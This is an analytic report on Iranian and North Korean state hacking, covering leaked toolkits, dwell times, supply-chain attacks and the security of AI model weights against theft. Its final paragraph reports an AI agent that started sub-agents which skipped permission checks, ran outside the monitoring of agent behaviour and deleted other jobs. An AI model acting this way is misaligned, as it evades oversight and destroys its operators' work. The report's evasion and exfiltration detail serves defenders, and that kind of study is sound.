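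Other operators had less trouble. One report describes the theft of more than 74 gigabytes from Qistas, a legal-services company, where the operators controlled the system that manages user accounts and got past security products from Sophos and Trend Micro. If the report is accurate, this careless organisation could steal a large amount of data from a company with commercial security products. But operators wrote these reports for bosses who judged them on results, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

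The fourth episode contained the department's purchasing records. According to DomainTools, the main spreadsheet has about 170 rows listing domains, hosting companies and prices, along with more than 80 email addresses and their plaintext passwords. To buy a server, staff invented a customer, opened a ProtonMail account in that name, paid a small sum in cryptocurrency and recorded all the details.

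The purchases looked to a hosting company like the work of many unrelated customers, so someone who investigated one server would have had trouble finding the next. But the department undid much of this protection by recording the false customers in one spreadsheet. It also reused some accounts. Three ProtonMail addresses appear both in Charming Kitten's correspondence and in hosting records for Moses Staff, the supposedly independent activists who leaked Israeli data.

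We do not know how the files got out, so the leak itself is weak evidence of carelessness. Department 40 reportedly left servers and passwords usable for weeks afterward, even though it could have changed the passwords, which is better evidence.

### Which parts of the files are reliable

CloudSEK judged the first files credible because they used Persian names and Iranian calendar dates, the working hours matched Tehran's, and researchers already associated the methods with Charming Kitten. These are reasonable checks, but a well-informed forger could pass them all.

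Later checks found evidence that would be harder to fake. CloudSEK's *Kitten Had the Map all Along* (2026) reports that the leaked source code for the group's BellaCiao malware matched an analysis that the security company Bitdefender published in 2023. Independent analysts looked up ten Bitcoin addresses from the payment records and found that the amounts matched the public blockchain exactly. The match proves that the payments happened but not who made them, because a forger could copy real payments from the blockchain. The logins are probably the strongest evidence, because a forger would have had trouble producing working passwords for accounts and servers with a long history. Two of the listed ProtonMail accounts were still active in October 2025.

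Security companies disagree about some details. DomainTools dates the payments from 4 October 2023 to 11 December 2024, while CloudSEK gives 10 April 2023 to 12 November 2024. The companies seem to have read the same dates with the day and month in opposite orders. CloudSEK also says the group used each Bitcoin wallet for exactly two transactions, but DomainTools found one with 90, so the group was less strict about this than CloudSEK suggests.

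Other claims remain unverified:

- The files refer to an attack on the airline flydubai, but CloudSEK found no independent confirmation that it succeeded.
- Iran International reports that Department 40 helped prepare a failed plot to kill Israelis in Istanbul in 2022. The documents mention gathering intelligence for assassinations but not this plot, for which the outlet relies on one unnamed source.
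- CloudSEK treats Al-Qassam Cyber Fighters, a name used in attacks on American banks, as part of the same group. Its evidence includes a payment note naming a related domain, which is thin support for a claim about years of attacks.
- CloudSEK also argues that the hacking prepared the way for Iran's missile strikes in early 2026, because the group had earlier targeted every country that Iran struck. As the company admits, Iran may simply have had the same enemies in both cases.

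KittenBusters also named staff, including Vahid Molavi, whom the timesheets list as an operator. CloudSEK describes the roles of several others, some known only by their first names. The paperwork is good evidence that these people were on the payroll, but weaker evidence that a particular person carried out a particular attack.

Nobody has publicly established who KittenBusters are. They might be insiders, a foreign intelligence service or independent hackers. They chose what to publish, so the files could give a misleading picture even if they are genuine. A mostly genuine collection could also contain a few altered documents.

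### Lab Dookhtegan's release of APT34 tools

A similar leak began in late March 2019, when an anonymous account called Lab Dookhtegan started publishing APT34's tools on Telegram. The same account later accused a contractor in the COBALT MIRAGE case. Researchers link APT34, also called OilRig, to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. The release included source code for two backdoors, Poison Frog and Glimpse, which hid their traffic in DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a website's address. It also included web shells, stolen passwords, and the names and photographs of people the account accused of working for the ministry.

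Researchers could check much of this against earlier attacks. The security company Palo Alto Networks recognised the backdoors as ones it already tracked. It counted nearly 13,000 sets of stolen login details and more than 100 web shells on victims' servers. The material concerned 97 organisations in 27 countries, and for many of them the leak may have been the first sign of an intrusion.

The source of the leak is still unknown. Lab Dookhtegan (roughly "sewn lips") presented itself as an opponent of the Iranian government. Whoever ran the account told the news site ZDNet that they had worked on one of APT34's campaigns, but ZDNet could not confirm this, and a foreign intelligence service might make the same claim. We can't tell whether APT34 had protected its tools badly or an insider had leaked them.

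### What defenders gain from leaked tools

Security companies normally have to work out how malware functions from the finished program. With the source code, they can see every feature, including ones the hackers have not yet used. They can also write better signatures, which are the patterns security software uses to recognise malicious files or traffic. CloudSEK recommended writing signatures from the BellaCiao code.

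Leaked code can also help defenders find installed backdoors. The secret numbers that activate KIM's Linux backdoor are the same in every copy. A defender could send them to a server on a port that doesn't normally use encryption, and an encrypted reply would suggest an infection. Saber and cyb0rg thought this method would probably work but that it needed more testing. They were more confident that administrators could find the backdoor by examining the server itself.

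Lists of victims and stolen passwords are often even more useful, because an organisation can act on them without technical analysis. South Korea could cancel the certificates on KIM's workstation once it knew which ones they were. A leak can even help an organisation detect hackers in its network before they find what they want. More often the leak comes too late, as it did for the Omani and Jordanian organisations whose data the operators had already copied.

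Hackers can also change their tools. The leaked BellaCiao code includes two versions, one written in Microsoft's .NET and the other in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. The group already had a third, written in C++. Security Affairs' *BellaCPP, Charming Kitten’s BellaCiao variant written in C++* reports that this version lacks the web shell built into the older PowerShell samples, so a signature based on that part of the leaked code would miss it. Publishing source code also lets other hackers copy it, which makes the tools less useful for attribution.

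A leak of tools doesn't reveal every place where the hackers used them. CloudSEK warned that Charming Kitten might still have access to Israeli networks from earlier attacks, even though its malware was now public. Some intruders also need no malware once they have a valid login. Backdoor signatures would not have flagged the people who entered Onnara with officials' certificates, although an alert for repeated failed logins might have.

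## How quickly victims have noticed these groups

The failed logins at Onnara, the South Korean government's work system, were in the records for almost three years without setting off an alert. Other victims have noticed North Korean hackers within an hour. The speed of detection depended mainly on what the hackers did inside the network, and much less on how well they had hidden their servers and identities.

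### What a victim can see

A company's security staff can see its own computers, accounts and network connections. Malware alerts come from endpoint-detection software, which works on laptops and ordinary servers but can't run on many VPN appliances, routers and hypervisors (programs that run several virtual computers on one physical machine). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual analysis of the intrusions Mandiant investigates, describes attackers who copy the virtual computers' disks at the hypervisor and take password databases from the copies. They never log in to the virtual computers, so security software there has nothing to detect.

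Mass password guessing is easy to spot in principle, because it produces many failed logins in a short time and a simple rule can flag them. A single login with a stolen password leaves one ordinary log entry. Software can still flag it if the place, device or hour is unusual for that employee, but employees travel, replace laptops and work late, so many such alerts are false. According to Mandiant, intruders who stay for more than a year often rely on real logins instead of their own malware.

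A bulk transfer stands out only if somebody measures how much data normally leaves a machine. Thieves can make it less obvious by sending a little at a time, or by uploading to a cloud service the company already uses. Only destruction can be detected without monitoring, because employees notice when their files are gone.

A traceable server may not trigger any of these alarms. When an operator controls malware through a rented server, the victim can record the connection between its own computer and the server. But only the operator, the hosting company and some network companies can see the connection between the operator and the server. If the operator's VPN fails, or the operator reuses a VPN exit from an earlier campaign, the mistake shows up on this second connection, so the victim sees only the address of an unfamiliar rented server. Similarly, an email provider can see that two personas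 share a recovery address, but the programmer who gets the job offer can't.

An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. Antivirus software blocked one of the hackers' tools at Oman's justice ministry, but the theft went ahead in the same session.

### How investigators measure dwell time

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the intrusion's discovery. To measure it, incident responders, the specialists whom companies call in after a break-in, search logs, copies of disks and samples of malware for the earliest trace of the intruder, such as a login from a suspicious address or a malicious file's creation date. They then count the days from that trace to the day the victim first learned of the intrusion. Dwell time doesn't include the time it takes to remove the intruder.

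The start date is harder to establish than the end date. Intruders delete logs and falsify file dates, and many companies keep logs for only 90 days. If the intruder arrived earlier than that, responders may find only a later trace and underestimate the dwell time. Mandiant gives the example of intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Google has linked to suspected Chinese spies. These intrusions lasted 393 days on average, so a company with 90 days of logs could not find out how the hackers got in.

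Across all the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers were present for a median of 14 days before being detected, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. Defenders have improved, but ransomware probably explains part of the fall, because ransomware attackers announce themselves. Google Cloud reported that in 2024 the median was five days when the attackers told the victim.

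Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases. An outsider, such as a security company or the police, told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that victims who found the intrusion themselves did so after a median of nine days, compared with 25 days when an outsider told them. In 2024, the medians were 10 and 26 days.

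In about a quarter of the cases (half of the 52%), the victim noticed the intrusion without help within nine days. Victims tend to find the obvious intrusions first, which leaves the well-hidden ones for outsiders, so the gap between nine and 25 days does not show that outsiders are slow to warn people. Stykas's messages to companies whose passwords he found on North Korean servers count as outside warnings.

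The medians for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired as fake employees are much longer. Mandiant reports 122 days, about four months, for each. The espionage figure covers hackers from every country, so it is only a rough guide to Iranian or North Korean spies. The IT worker figure is specific to North Korea, but those workers did not necessarily steal any files before they were noticed.

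All these figures come from intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. They therefore leave out intrusions that nobody has found, and may leave out those that a company stopped within an hour without Mandiant's help.

### A fake employee caught in 25 minutes

In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise phishing, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph to pass four video interviews and a background check. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes what happened after the company's Mac arrived.

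The first alerts came at 9:55 pm on 15 July. The new engineer was tampering with session history files, transferring suspicious files and running unauthorised software, and had used a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, to download malware. When security staff asked what was going on, he said he was following a router guide to fix a speed problem. He then said he was unavailable for a call, and after that he stopped responding. The staff isolated the laptop at about 10:20 pm.

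KnowBe4 reports that it lost no data. It gives new employees only restricted access at first, so the worker had little to steal. The false identity had passed every check, but KnowBe4 detected the worker promptly through alerts triggered by activity on the laptop.

He was also unusually easy to notice. North Korea's fake employees normally just do the job for the salary, which doesn't trigger malware alerts. That probably explains why the median time to notice such workers is 122 days rather than 25 minutes.

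### The Axios package

In March 2026, North Korean hackers tampered with Axios, a free code package for sending web requests. Developers download it about 100 million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. eSentire's *Examining the Blast Radius from the axios npm Supply Chain Compromise* counts 174,121 other packages that depend on it.

The hackers got in through Jason Saayman, the package's lead maintainer. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]* reproduces his account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted him and invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what he took to be fake staff profiles. He then joined a video meeting, apparently with several other people, and saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item,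 which was malware that gave the hackers control of his computer and access to his npm account.

The hackers published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. It brought in a second package, which ran automatically on installation and downloaded a backdoor. Huntress, a security company, saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication, according to the United Nations University article *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. Outsiders detected the attack at around 01:00. Users posted warnings on the project's page, and the hackers deleted them using Saayman's account. At 01:38 another Axios developer pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

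One of the people who noticed was a researcher at the security company Elastic. In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, Desimone (2026) describes a tool he had built three days earlier. It compared new releases of the 15,000 most popular packages with the previous versions and used an AI model to check whether the changes were malicious. When it flagged Axios, he emailed npm's security address, but the message bounced, so he posted on X. Elastic's own endpoint software had already raised alerts on a company machine that had installed the package, but the staff handling them knew only that something was wrong, not where it had come from.

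About 40 minutes is very fast, but the malware needed much less time. It contacted its server every 60 seconds, and Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that at least 135 computers among those the company monitors connected to the server before the package came down. It isn't clear how many lost passwords or keys. The 40 minutes also count only from the release of the malicious version. The hackers had taken over Saayman's computer some time earlier, and he apparently did not notice until they used it.

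Victims could see one lapse in this case but not another. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that hacks for money, partly because someone had connected to the malware's server from an Astrill VPN exit that the group had used before. The infected companies could not see that connection, so it helped investigators attribute the attack but did not help victims detect it.

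The malware itself had a flaw that was more useful to defenders. On every kind of computer, including Macs, it labeled its traffic as coming from Internet Explorer 8 on Windows XP, the same unusual label the group's earlier backdoor had used. A company that checked for Macs sending traffic with a Windows XP label could have spotted an infection after the first connection. However, the check had to be in place before the attack, and few companies have one.

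OpenAI was among the companies that ran the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated process for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and executed it. The process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded from the order and timing of the steps that the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data or intellectual property.

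That is OpenAI's own assessment, though it also hired an outside forensics firm. The company disclosed the incident on 10 April but didn't say when it had discovered it, so we can't judge from this case how quickly a leading AI developer notices North Korean malware. The case does show that such malware can run inside one. The process was set to accept new releases immediately. Even a one-day delay would have protected OpenAI, because other people found and removed the malicious version within three hours.

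### Bybit

The thieves who robbed Bybit took over a laptop belonging to a developer at Safe, Bybit's wallet supplier, on 4 February 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). They took the cryptocurrency 17 days later, on 21 February, according to Four Pillars' timeline. Bybit discovered the theft that same day because the money was missing.

The intrusion was discovered only after the loss, though almost immediately. The dwell time of 17 days is close to the median for all of Mandiant's cases, so the thieves did not need exceptional stealth. They only had to finish before anyone at Safe or Bybit noticed them, and public exposure afterward mattered little to them.

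### Fourteen months in Albania's government

Iranian state hackers spent much longer, about 14 months, inside the Albanian government's network before they attacked it in July 2022 with ransomware and a wiper, a program that destroys data. This timeline comes from *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022) by CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, which investigated the attack with the FBI.

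The hackers copied email periodically during that time. The Record's *CISA* (2022) reports that they got in through a software flaw known since 2019, stole email throughout 2021, and by May 2022 were exploring the network and collecting more passwords. Each of these could have left traces in logs. None of this suggests great care, yet the hackers kept their access until they chose to destroy things.

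By then the hackers had long had the email, so the espionage was discovered only after the fact. The destruction could at least have been detected in time, since the hackers began moving around the network about two months before the attack. A defender who found them in May or June might have saved the systems but could not have recovered the email.

### The Middle Eastern infrastructure intrusion

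In May 2025 the network-security equipment maker Fortinet described an intrusion at a critical infrastructure operator in the Middle East. It attributed the attack to an Iranian state-sponsored group whose methods resembled Lemon Sandstorm's, another known group. The activity lasted close to two years, from at least May 2023 to February 2025, and there were signs of an earlier compromise in 2021.

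The hackers went unnoticed for only part of that time. They entered through the VPN with stolen logins, installed several backdoors and web shells, and later copied selected email. In late November 2024 the victim began to shut them out, and they responded by installing more backdoors. After losing their access in December, they tried to return by exploiting other software and phishing employees. The dwell time was therefore at most about 18 months, counting from May 2023, and the victim spent the rest of the two years trying to remove the hackers and keep them out.

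Eighteen months gave the hackers enough time to steal email. Fortinet also suspected that they were preparing for a possible later attack, but it found no confirmed intrusion into the network that controls the physical equipment. If they intended to cause damage, the victim noticed them in time to prevent it.

### The backdoor inside HAProxy

A North Korean toolkit revealed in September 2026 had been carefully hidden. Rapid7's *DPRK APTs* (2026) describes intrusions at two South Korean organisations, one in the car industry and one in the media. Both used HAProxy, a load balancer, which is a program that distributes requests from a website's visitors among several servers.

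The hackers replaced HAProxy with a copy of the same version that contained a backdoor, and the website continued to work. To give a command, an operator sent what looked like a request for a small image. The backdoor intercepted the request before it reached the servers behind HAProxy, so those servers had no record of it. The backdoor then subtracted the connection from HAProxy's own traffic counts, so an administrator checking them would have seen nothing extra.

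Other programs in the toolkit recorded the passwords administrators typed, removed incriminating lines from system logs and gave a malicious file the same date as a legitimate one. One program normally contacted its server only once every 12 hours. The backdoor could also insert malicious code into a web page for selected visitors and send everyone else the usual page.

The same developers made careless mistakes that helped Rapid7. They left the backdoor's name, "ted", in the finished program. They used one unusual letter-substitution code in several tools, and Rapid7 found more malware by searching for that code. Public lists already associated the toolkit's servers with APT37, a North Korean group that Mandiant places under a different ministry from the bureau behind Lazarus. A victim could have checked its outgoing connections against those lists, if the addresses had been added by then.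 The other mistakes were visible only to someone who already had a copy of the malware.

The hackers could have stayed for many months, but we can't tell from the evidence how long. Rapid7 thinks the campaign probably began in early 2025, which would allow a dwell time of a year and a half, but it could not establish a timeline or work out how the hackers had got in. The infected version of HAProxy was released in November 2024, so the backdoor cannot be older than that. In mid-2025, somebody, possibly a victim who was already suspicious, uploaded parts of the toolkit to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

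Rapid7 has only medium confidence that the hackers were North Korean, based on their targets, their servers and the similarity to earlier campaigns.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Group | Aim | Time to detection | Who noticed | Objective met first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, July 2024 | North Korean IT worker | Wages or access to systems | Isolated about 25 minutes after the first alert | KnowBe4's security staff | No |
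| Axios, March 2026 | UNC1069 (North Korea) | Money | About 40 minutes from the malicious release | Outside researchers and users | Partly: the backdoor ran on at least 135 computers |
| Bybit, February 2025 | TraderTraitor (North Korea) | Cryptocurrency | 17 days | Bybit, after the loss | Yes |
| Albania, 2021–2022 | Iranian state hackers | Espionage, then destruction | About 14 months | The hackers revealed themselves | Yes |
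| Middle Eastern infrastructure, 2023–2025 | Iranian group resembling Lemon Sandstorm | Espionage, perhaps preparation for an attack | Up to about 18 months from May 2023 | The victim or its responders | Email theft, yes; no known sabotage |
| HAProxy toolkit, reported September 2026 | Probably North Korean | Long-term surveillance | Unknown | Rapid7 identified the toolkit | Probably, at least in part |

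Of the six victims, only KnowBe4 clearly stopped the intruder from getting anything. These cases are well known because they were unusually fast, costly or long, so they don't show how often victims catch intruders in time. Companies also have little reason to publicise every intruder they stop on the first day, so timely detections may be more common than the table suggests.

Detection times in the table differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and the hackers' care with servers and identities explains little of this. The KnowBe4 worker got through four interviews with a false identity, but the company caught him in under half an hour because he set off alarms on a computer that somebody was watching. The hackers in Albania used a flaw that had been public for years, yet they stayed for more than a year.

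### Haste, stealth and attacks meant to be noticed

An intruder can avoid being stopped by being hard to detect or by finishing quickly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a growing split between criminals, who aim for speed, and espionage groups, which try to stay as long as possible. North Korea does both, and its cryptocurrency thieves behave more like the criminals, although they work for a state.

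A thief who works quickly needs to stay hidden only until the theft is complete. The Bybit thieves would have failed if Safe had found them on the sixteenth day, but discovery on the eighteenth came too late to stop the transfer. They could take risks that a spy could not, such as using a server that investigators would connect to North Korea within days. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years has much more to lose, because discovery cuts off access to all later messages. The person who built the HAProxy backdoor therefore had a good reason to falsify traffic counts. The Axios hackers had less reason to hide their activity. They deleted some of their traces, but somebody was bound to notice the attack soon because it released malware to the users of one of the world's most popular packages.

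Fake employees fall somewhere in between. They earn a salary for as long as they go undetected, so most have an incentive to stay quiet and do passable work. But one who decides to steal files can do it in a hurry, since losing the job matters less once they have the files.

Destructive hackers choose when the victim finds out. Wipers and public boasts fail if nobody notices them. Ababil of Minab, for example, publicly announced its attack on LA Metro. Ransomware criminals also reveal themselves, because they have to ask for payment. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 44% of victims first heard about the intrusion from the attackers.

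Counting these announcements as detections makes Iranian hackers look easier to catch than they are, because the hackers revealed themselves on purpose by running a wiper or boasting on Telegram. A better measure of a defender is whether it found the hackers before the announcement. Albania's government apparently did not, although it had about 14 months. If the hackers had wanted only the email, they would have had no reason to run the wiper and might have stayed even longer.

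## What a quiet theft of model weights would require

The hackers in the Albanian government's network revealed their presence by destroying data. A thief who copied a model's weights would have no reason to do anything so visible, and would need to stay hidden only until the copying finished. The time needed depends mainly on the file's size and how fast data can leave the network.

### How weights differ from money and email

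Bybit discovered its loss the same day because the cryptocurrency was gone. If someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has them and the model keeps working. The only evidence is traces of the copying, such as an odd login, a record that someone read the file, or unusual outgoing traffic. Email theft also leaves the originals in place, which is partly why Iranian hackers could keep copying Albanian officials' messages for so long.

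Stolen cryptocurrency also leaves a public trail, because thieves have to move it across blockchains that anyone can read. Someone with stolen weights can run the model on their own computers, where no outsider sees it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) names only two other things a thief would need: the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that specifies how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A model of about one terabyte needs roughly 8 to 16 high-end AI chips, and North Korea or Iran could probably get that many despite sanctions. The developer might still learn of the theft later if the thief sold or published the weights.

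In other ways weights are harder to steal than email. A mailbox is usually a few gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up hundreds or thousands. Every stolen email is useful to the thief, but half a set of weights is not a working model. A defender who notices the transfer halfway through can therefore still prevent the theft, and has more time to notice it than if the thief were copying a list of passwords.

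Weights should also be stored on far fewer machines than email. RAND advises developers to keep them only on servers, never on employees' own devices, and to limit all copies to a small number of closely monitored systems. But researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expects this to become rarer.

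A commercial model also has to run in every data centre that serves its customers. Anthropic's new computing capacity comes from several providers whose security is uneven, according to a security blog's summary of the company's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### How long the transfer would take

The time needed to move a file follows from its size and the average speed of the connection:

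time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second

A 1 TB file has 10¹² bytes of eight bits each, so transferring it at 100 megabits per second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about nine days.

| Average rate | Data moved per day | Time for 1 TB | What a defender would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 TB | About 22 hours | Notice the transfer and cut it off the same day, even at a weekend |
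| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | About 9 days | Check outgoing traffic every few days and act on what looks wrong |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | About 93 days | Recognise a small but persistent flow within three months |

One terabyte is a realistic size for a large model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters stored at roughly one byte each, for a total of about 1 TB. A later version stores most of its parameters at half a byte each and takes up about 0.6 TB.

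Developers don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models, which could be smaller or much larger. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models reach terabytes and would keep growing, but its figure for GPT-4 comes from an interview with someone outside OpenAI. Transfer time is proportional to size, so a 3 TB model would take almost three days at the fastest rate in the table and nine months at the slowest. These times assume a steady, uninterrupted connection.

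In the hypothetical March theft, the operator copied a model over a weekend. For a 1 TB file, that would take an average of about 46 megabits per second, and many home connections are fast enough. If nothing limits traffic out of the systems that hold the weights, the transfer is probably the shortest part of the operation, and the defender's best chance to stop the theft comes earlier, while the intruder is still looking for the file.

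Even the slower rates are not very reassuring by themselves. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would finish within the 14 days that intruders typically had before Mandiant's clients noticed them, and at 1 megabit per second, within the 122-day median for espionage. The comparison is rough, because those periods also include the time a thief spends finding the weights, and because a frontier developer should watch its most valuable file more closely than an ordinary company watches its network. But a limit on outgoing traffic only delays a theft, so it helps only if someone is looking for intruders in the meantime.

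A defender can use the formula in reverse to choose a limit. For the theft of 1 TB to take at least a year, total outbound traffic from the systems that hold the weights would have to average no more than about 0.25 megabits per second. That is very tight for a working AI service, since about 150 simultaneous customers, each receiving 50 tokens (word fragments) a second at about four bytes per token, would use the whole allowance. Developers also have legitimate reasons to move weights between data centres, so a practical limit needs exceptions, each with its own checks.

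This may be why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work and still not stop a thief. The first group seems right about storage and research systems, where large transfers should be rare. The second group's objection is stronger for systems that serve the public.

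North Korean and Iranian hackers have moved large amounts of data before, though rarely from one place. The 31.5 TB in the Mabna case came from 322 universities, an average of about 98 GB each. Charming Kitten's operators reported taking 74 GB from Qistas. Either amount is less than a tenth of a 1 TB model, but the hackers might have been able to take more and already had everything they wanted. Stykas copied 5 TB from North Korean servers over 22 months, an average of about 0.7 megabits per second, which shows that a slow transfer can go on for a long time if nobody is watching.

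The size of the file helps protect weights, but not research ideas such as a more efficient way to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the theft of these ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They are valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An intruder who took a few documents would need almost no bandwidth, but would then need the chips, data and staff to train a model. North Korea and Iran have far fewer of these resources than China does, so finished weights would probably be more useful to them.

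### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level (SL), from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system should probably stop an OC3 operation, and the other levels match in the same way. The table combines the two scales and lists the defences most relevant to copying weights.

| Level | What one operation is comparable to | Typical attackers | Defences added at this level |
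|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Access controls and access logs |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of copies of the weights |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; automatic alerts for unusual activity; decoys |
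| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with help from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware; hardware protection for the monitoring logs |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states' top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network |

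At SL4, the limits on output move into hardware because RAND no longer trusts ordinary software. A software limit is only as reliable as the machine that enforces it, and a state may know of flaws in that machine that nobody else has found. RAND also wants more independent layers of defence as the attackers improve, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible with existing technology.

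The levels cover the whole route from the outside world to the weights, including the break-in, so a rating is not an estimate of the chance that a developer would notice an attacker who is already inside. An attacker needs only one route, so a developer with excellent defences around its main servers could still lose the weights through a less secure second copy.

The experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

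### Where North Korean and Iranian teams fit

RAND grades operations rather than countries, so the same state's hackers can run both OC2 and OC4 operations. Its definition of OC2 includes capable groups carrying out untargeted or low-priority attacks. That fits most of Contagious Interview, in which perhaps 31 operators handled thousands of infected developers and can't have spent long on any one company. The Bybit thieves, by contrast, tailored their attack to one customer of one supplier. That looks like at least OC3, and possibly OC4, although no outsider knows how many people worked on it.

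North Korea could afford an OC4 operation. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, presumably each year, and the $10 million for such an operation would be between 1% and 3% of that. The estimate comes from a defector's 2015 interview with the BBC, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

An operation in OC5, RAND's top category, could cost up to $1 billion, which may be more than the whole programme costs. Money may matter less since the Bybit theft, which brought in about $1.4 billion. But OC5 also requires skills years ahead of public knowledge and access developed over decades, and North Korea's exposed operations show neither. The HAProxy backdoor was clever, but a good team of ten could probably have written it.

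Iran's exposed units look smaller. Department 40 has about 60 people and many targets, so it could not give 100 specialists to one company for a year. The contractor group that the Treasury sanctioned in August 2026 had six members. Iranian agencies could pool several units for an important target, and both Iran and North Korea give their hackers legal cover, one of the state resources on RAND's list. OC3 still seems the best guess for most Iranian operations, with OC4 possible for a few. The strikes of February 2026 make even this estimate uncertain.

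Fake employees are hard to place on a scale of money and manpower. RAND describes insiders as having far fewer resources than the other attackers in OC3 but significant access to sensitive systems. It groups them together because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. It also lists placing a job candidate among the ways to steal weights. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which says the company has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". The quoted passage doesn't name North Korea, but North Korean IT workers use the same method. A fake employee would still need a way to copy the weights, which most employees at a well-run developer should not have.

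AI could also make the boundaries between RAND's categories less clear. RAND defines each category as *comparable to* a certain number of people, so a team of ten with AI systems that can do specialists' work might carry out what used to be an OC4 operation. In its August report, Anthropic expects attackers to gain from better models faster than defenders can improve, according to ai.rud.is.

Most of these teams' known operations, then, belong at OC2 or OC3. North Korea's best teams could plausibly reach OC4 if their superiors made a particular model a priority, and Iran's best teams might too. A developer's chances against them depend heavily on whether its security is closer to SL3 or SL4.

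### What developers do now

Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most developers. It uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, whose numbers do not correspond exactly to RAND's. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which Anthropic published in May 2025, described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One control, which the company called preliminary, limited how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

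The August 2026 report lists ten controls, which ai.rud.is summarises. Several of them would hinder methods that North Korean and Iranian hackers often use:

- Two people have to approve access to the weights, so one employee's stolen login is not enough.
- Hardware security keys, checks on devices and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts make stolen passwords and cookies much less useful. The system also rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations.
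- Computers run only approved programs, which should stop most malware hidden in a fake coding test.
- The network is divided into segments, cloud storage is confined to certain locations, and outgoing bandwidth is limited, so moving a large file out is slow even for someone who has reached it.
- A central monitoring system looks for unusual activity.

Outsiders can't tell how well these work. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six. It also does not appear to have published its bandwidth limit, so outsiders don't know whether a thief would need a day or three months to copy the weights out.

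According to the report, these protections are not meant to stop either sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use novel chains of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

This is an important admission, but it still leaves Anthropic with some defence against states. Most of the North Korean and Iranian break-ins described so far relied on phishing, stolen logins or flaws that had been public for months or years. Anthropic's controls should work against those methods no matter who uses them. A fake employee is a harder case, because it isn't clear how skilled or well placed an insider must be for Anthropic to count them as sophisticated.

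Two incidents in the same report give some idea of how well Anthropic notices problems. In one, an employee gave an AI agent a task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring of AI agents' behaviour, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. An agent that had only read files might have gone unnoticed, although other systems monitor the network. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring of AI agents still doesn't cover all use of sensitive computers.

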